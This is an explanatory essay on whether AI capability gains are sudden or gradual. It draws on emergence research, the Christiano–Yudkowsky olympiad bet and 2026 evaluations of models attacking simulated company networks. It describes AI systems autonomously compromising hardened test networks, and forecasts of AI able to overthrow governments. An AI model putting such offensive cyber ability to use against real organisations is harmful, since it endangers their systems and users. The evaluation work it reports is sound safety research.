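People disagree about whether the same few years of AI progress were sudden or gradual, often because they mean different things by "sudden". An ability appears suddenly within a training run if the model shows almost none of it for most of the run and then gains it in a short stretch. It appears suddenly between successive models if one release fails at a task and the next succeeds reliably. Progress is sudden relative to a trend if it is much faster than several years of earlier results implied.

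Progress is often sudden in one sense but gradual in another. Reinforcement learning (RL) with an all-or-nothing reward can teach a model one type of puzzle abruptly, while its average score across hundreds of types rises smoothly. If the time horizon doubles every four months, two models released a year apart have time horizons that differ eightfold, which feels like a leap to users but is on trend. A trend can also steepen without a leap, as the ECI may have done in 2024. In much of the dispute, people use evidence about one kind of suddenness to argue about another.

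### Emergence and scoring rules

The academic debate began with jumps in performance between smaller and larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. On arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until about 13 billion parameters, when their accuracy rose sharply. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

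Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$ and the answer has $L$ digits, its chance of a fully correct answer is about $p^L$, which stays near zero for a long time even if $p$ improves steadily. When they instead counted how many digits GPT-3 models would have to change to correct their answers, the jump in arithmetic became a smooth improvement. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models' accuracy was measurably above chance.

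"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, the large collection of tasks that supplied many of the original examples of emergent abilities. More than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities there occurred under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct multiple-choice option first. The paper also shows that ordinary image-recognition networks can appear to gain abilities suddenly when they are scored harshly.

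Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. They found tasks on which small models assigned more probability to the right answer while their accuracy stayed flat.

Later work suggests that continuous scoring removes some jumps but not all of them. In Du's 2024 experiments, some abilities still appeared only below a certain pretraining loss. Schaeffer and colleagues reported the same year that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast partly because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which change less regularly with scale. None of this work was about large-scale RL, where an all-or-nothing reward can delay the learning itself, and a jump caused by that delay would remain under any scoring rule.

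### A hundred steps in a row

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument matters most for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the whole attempt. The chance of finishing is the per-step reliability raised to the power of 100:

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed before a mistake | Chance of completing all 100 |
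|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 19 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 63 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 95 | 90% |

A tester who reports only complete successes will see almost no ability at 95% accuracy per step and a strong ability at 99%. Counting the steps completed gives some warning, because at 95% the model already gets about a fifth of the way through the task.

How abrupt the change looks also depends on how often people test. If the error rate starts at 5% and halves every four months, the chance of success goes from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% over 16 months. Someone who tests every four months sees each of these increases, while someone who tests once a year sees a rise from 0.6% to 53% between one test and the next.

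Real agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 95% of the time and cannot recover from errors, it has a 0.6% chance of finishing. If it repairs four-fifths of its errors, only 1% of its steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing rises to 37% with the same first-try accuracy. RL rewards attempts that succeed, so it encourages agents to check and correct their work. It could therefore produce large gains on long tasks while performance on short tasks hardly changes.

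The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but often they aren't. GPT-5, for example, failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If a model can't do one step of a 100-step task, its success rate stays at zero until it learns that step, however reliable it becomes at the other 99. Counting the steps the model completes gives less warning in that case, because it keeps stopping at the same place.

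Even a smooth improvement can have abrupt practical effects, because people often act only when performance passes a threshold. A company may not use an agent that completes 37% of its assignments, since someone has to check all of them, but may hand over the work once the agent completes 90%. An attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught needs a much lower success rate. At a success rate of 0.6%, 100 independent attempts have a 45% chance of producing at least one success. A dangerous ability may therefore start to matter while models still score close to zero on tests of it.

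### The olympiad bet

The best-known dispute about whether AI progress is gradual or sudden is between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano expected progress to be continuous, because in a field with many well-funded competitors somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of an important system first. Yudkowsky thought AI might have only modest effects on the world until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

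Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky listed events he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect the $10 trillion training run until after the main danger from AI had arrived, and neither event would settle the argument soon. They eventually chose to bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

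In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold under contest conditions at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem and, with less thought, about 20% that one would win bronze or silver. Both considered gold unlikely, and Christiano's 8% was close to the 8.6% that experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

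In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. It solved five of the six problems and missed the last, which was the hardest under the rule in the bet. Google also reported a gold-level result. A later comment on Christiano's post says that a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed the outcome.

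Christiano also set out in advance how much credit he thought the winner should get, measured in bits:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1,\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13$$

Yudkowsky would earn one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano about an eighth of a bit if none did. Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Commenters objected that this was far too much for a question each man had thought about for a few hours, and Christiano agreed it would be reasonable to update very little.

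Yudkowsky's supporters can point out that Christiano conceded in advance that losing might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. He wrote that it might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and that it would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow.

Christiano had also said in advance that the bet would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He planned to update less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. There had also been an intermediate step in 2024, when a Google system scored at silver level, one point short of gold, though it took up to three days on some problems.

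The bet was a better test of how fast AI would progress than of how smoothly. Going from silver to gold in a year is fast, but it doesn't look much like a sudden jump from no ability. Someone who expects jumps should give a relatively high probability both to years of little progress and to a sudden large gain, so a bet on how much the best result would improve from one year to the next would have better separated that view from an expectation of gradual progress. The method was also a surprise, because Wei credited general-purpose RL and more computation per answer rather than a technique built for olympiad problems.

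Christiano's current forecasts show that someone can expect AI progress to be both gradual and fast. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* covers the three lectures and interview he gave to Dwarkesh Patel that month. Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" that within a year developers would produce AI much better than people at almost everything. Patel summarised his view as a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government would arrive within that year. Christiano put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He wants them to pause work on better frontier algorithms until security and alignment have caught up.

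thezvi remarks that, apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. A continuous process can leave very little time if it speeds itself up. Suppose some measure of ability takes eight months to double and, because AI helps with the research, each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The second takes 6.4 months and the third 5.1, and the whole endless series would fit into 40 months. Some limit would stop it first, but every point on the curve before then would follow smoothly from the last.

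### Hacking ability in 2026

Cybersecurity is a useful test of these ideas because testers measured models' cyber capabilities repeatedly during 2026 and had published or recorded what they expected. Before that, scores had already jumped. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later. OpenAI expected later models to continue the trend and began planning as though each new one might reach its "high" level of cyber capability.

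The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, estimates their time horizon on hacking tasks at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. A model exactly on the February trend could therefore surprise someone still using the November one, because after a year its horizon would be about twice as long as they expected.

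Two models released in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under a tight token limit. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

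Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index like the ECI. In April, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw, so these leads mainly reflect that skill.

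Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump in it is weaker. Compared with their 2025 average, 21 organisations together recorded 142% more serious flaws in April and 262% more in May, just as Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the companies may simply have searched much harder. A security startup claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

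AISI's simulated networks show how all-or-nothing scoring affects measured progress in real models. In one of them, The Last Ones, taking over a small, weakly defended company network requires 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the best earlier model, a gain of about 38%. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A headline about only that first complete takeover would make the change look much larger than six more steps.

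In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip calls Mythos "a dangerous threshold effect". In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi thinks it was not a break in trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to make models larger, though he counts that renewed ability as a break in itself. Both descriptions are compatible with Epoch AI's figure of a seven-month lead, which is considerable but does not amount to years of progress at once.

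### The network that AISI expected to last

The most striking jump came in the autumn, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. The network was much better protected than The Last Ones and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, but progress was still faster than they predicted.

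GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model, failed every attempt at the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, with one further run lost to an infrastructure problem. With so few runs, the true success rates could still be as low as about 76% and 78%.

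Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the setup made the task easier than attacking a real company. AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections that worked poorly inside the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September onward. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords.

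Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's design. It warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

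The configuration error made the test less realistic, and it may also have made the improvement look more sudden, because it let the models skip a stage that might have stopped some of their runs. On a corrected network, GPT-6 Astra might succeed only some of the time, and the change from Sol would look less like going from never succeeding to always succeeding. AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately, which should show how much the error helped the models.

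Graded tests of the same two models point the same way. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI, gives these results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, shown here beside AISI's:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
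| FrontierCyber, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attack scenarios) | 27% | 59% |

Astra's gains over Sol are large on everything except the most difficult challenges, where neither model solved anything. But Sol already succeeded sometimes on most of these tests. Astra succeeded about four and a half times as often on the easy challenges, and roughly twice as often on the medium and hard ones and on CyScenarioBench. A forecaster who saw only the Zero Energy result would conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly, while one who saw only the Artificial Analysis index, on which the two models almost tie, would have noticed no jump.

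The size of the jump also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Epoch AI lists CyScenarioBench scores of 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. GPT-6 Astra's 59% is 32 points above the score of OpenAI's previous model, but 22 points above that of Mythos 5, the best earlier model from another developer. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so Mythos 5 or another model might have solved part or all of the network before September.

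The Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. No model had done this on AISI's earlier networks, and AISI regards it as new in kind. It may reflect a real change in what models can do, or the earlier networks, which contained planted routes, may never have required it.

When models succeed on every attempt, the success rate can no longer show improvement, but cost and time still can. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both score 100%, but the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with the first to $168 with the second, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. For defenders, the practical change was still abrupt. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba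 de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the centre expects models with freely downloadable weights to reach this level during 2027.

### How much of the gain came from RL

Developers have said little about why their models became so much better at hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks the ability increasingly comes from general improvement in programming and autonomy rather than from explicit training. Claude Opus 5 fits that explanation, since it exploited software flaws well although Anthropic had kept cybersecurity tasks out of its training. OpenAI has credited both pretraining and RL for GPT-6 Astra's abilities overall, but Diario TI reports that the company did not comment on the Zero Energy results.

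RL can still contribute to a capability that emerges as a by-product of better programming, because developers use RL heavily to teach programming and long computer tasks. The clearest case is the jump from 27% to 76% in 2025. Both models date from the period when OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat, so most of the gain must come from post-training, longer work on each problem and better tools. OpenAI hasn't separated the effects of these three factors.

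Mythos Preview provides similar but weaker evidence. Epoch AI found that an early version was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that Anthropic gave to companies in April was much stronger. AISI also tested two versions, and the newer one completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It was also the first model to complete a second network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Versions of one model usually share most of their pretraining, so later training, probably including RL, is the most likely cause of the improvement. A large gain can therefore arrive without a new model name, and a forecaster who dates progress by product launches may miss it.

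The jump from Sol to the Astra models is harder to attribute, because pretraining had begun to improve quickly again. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell almost two-thirds as much between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra as it had in the more than three years between GPT-4 and Sol. OpenAI presumably changed its RL over the same months, and it has published no test that varies either pretraining or RL while holding the other fixed.
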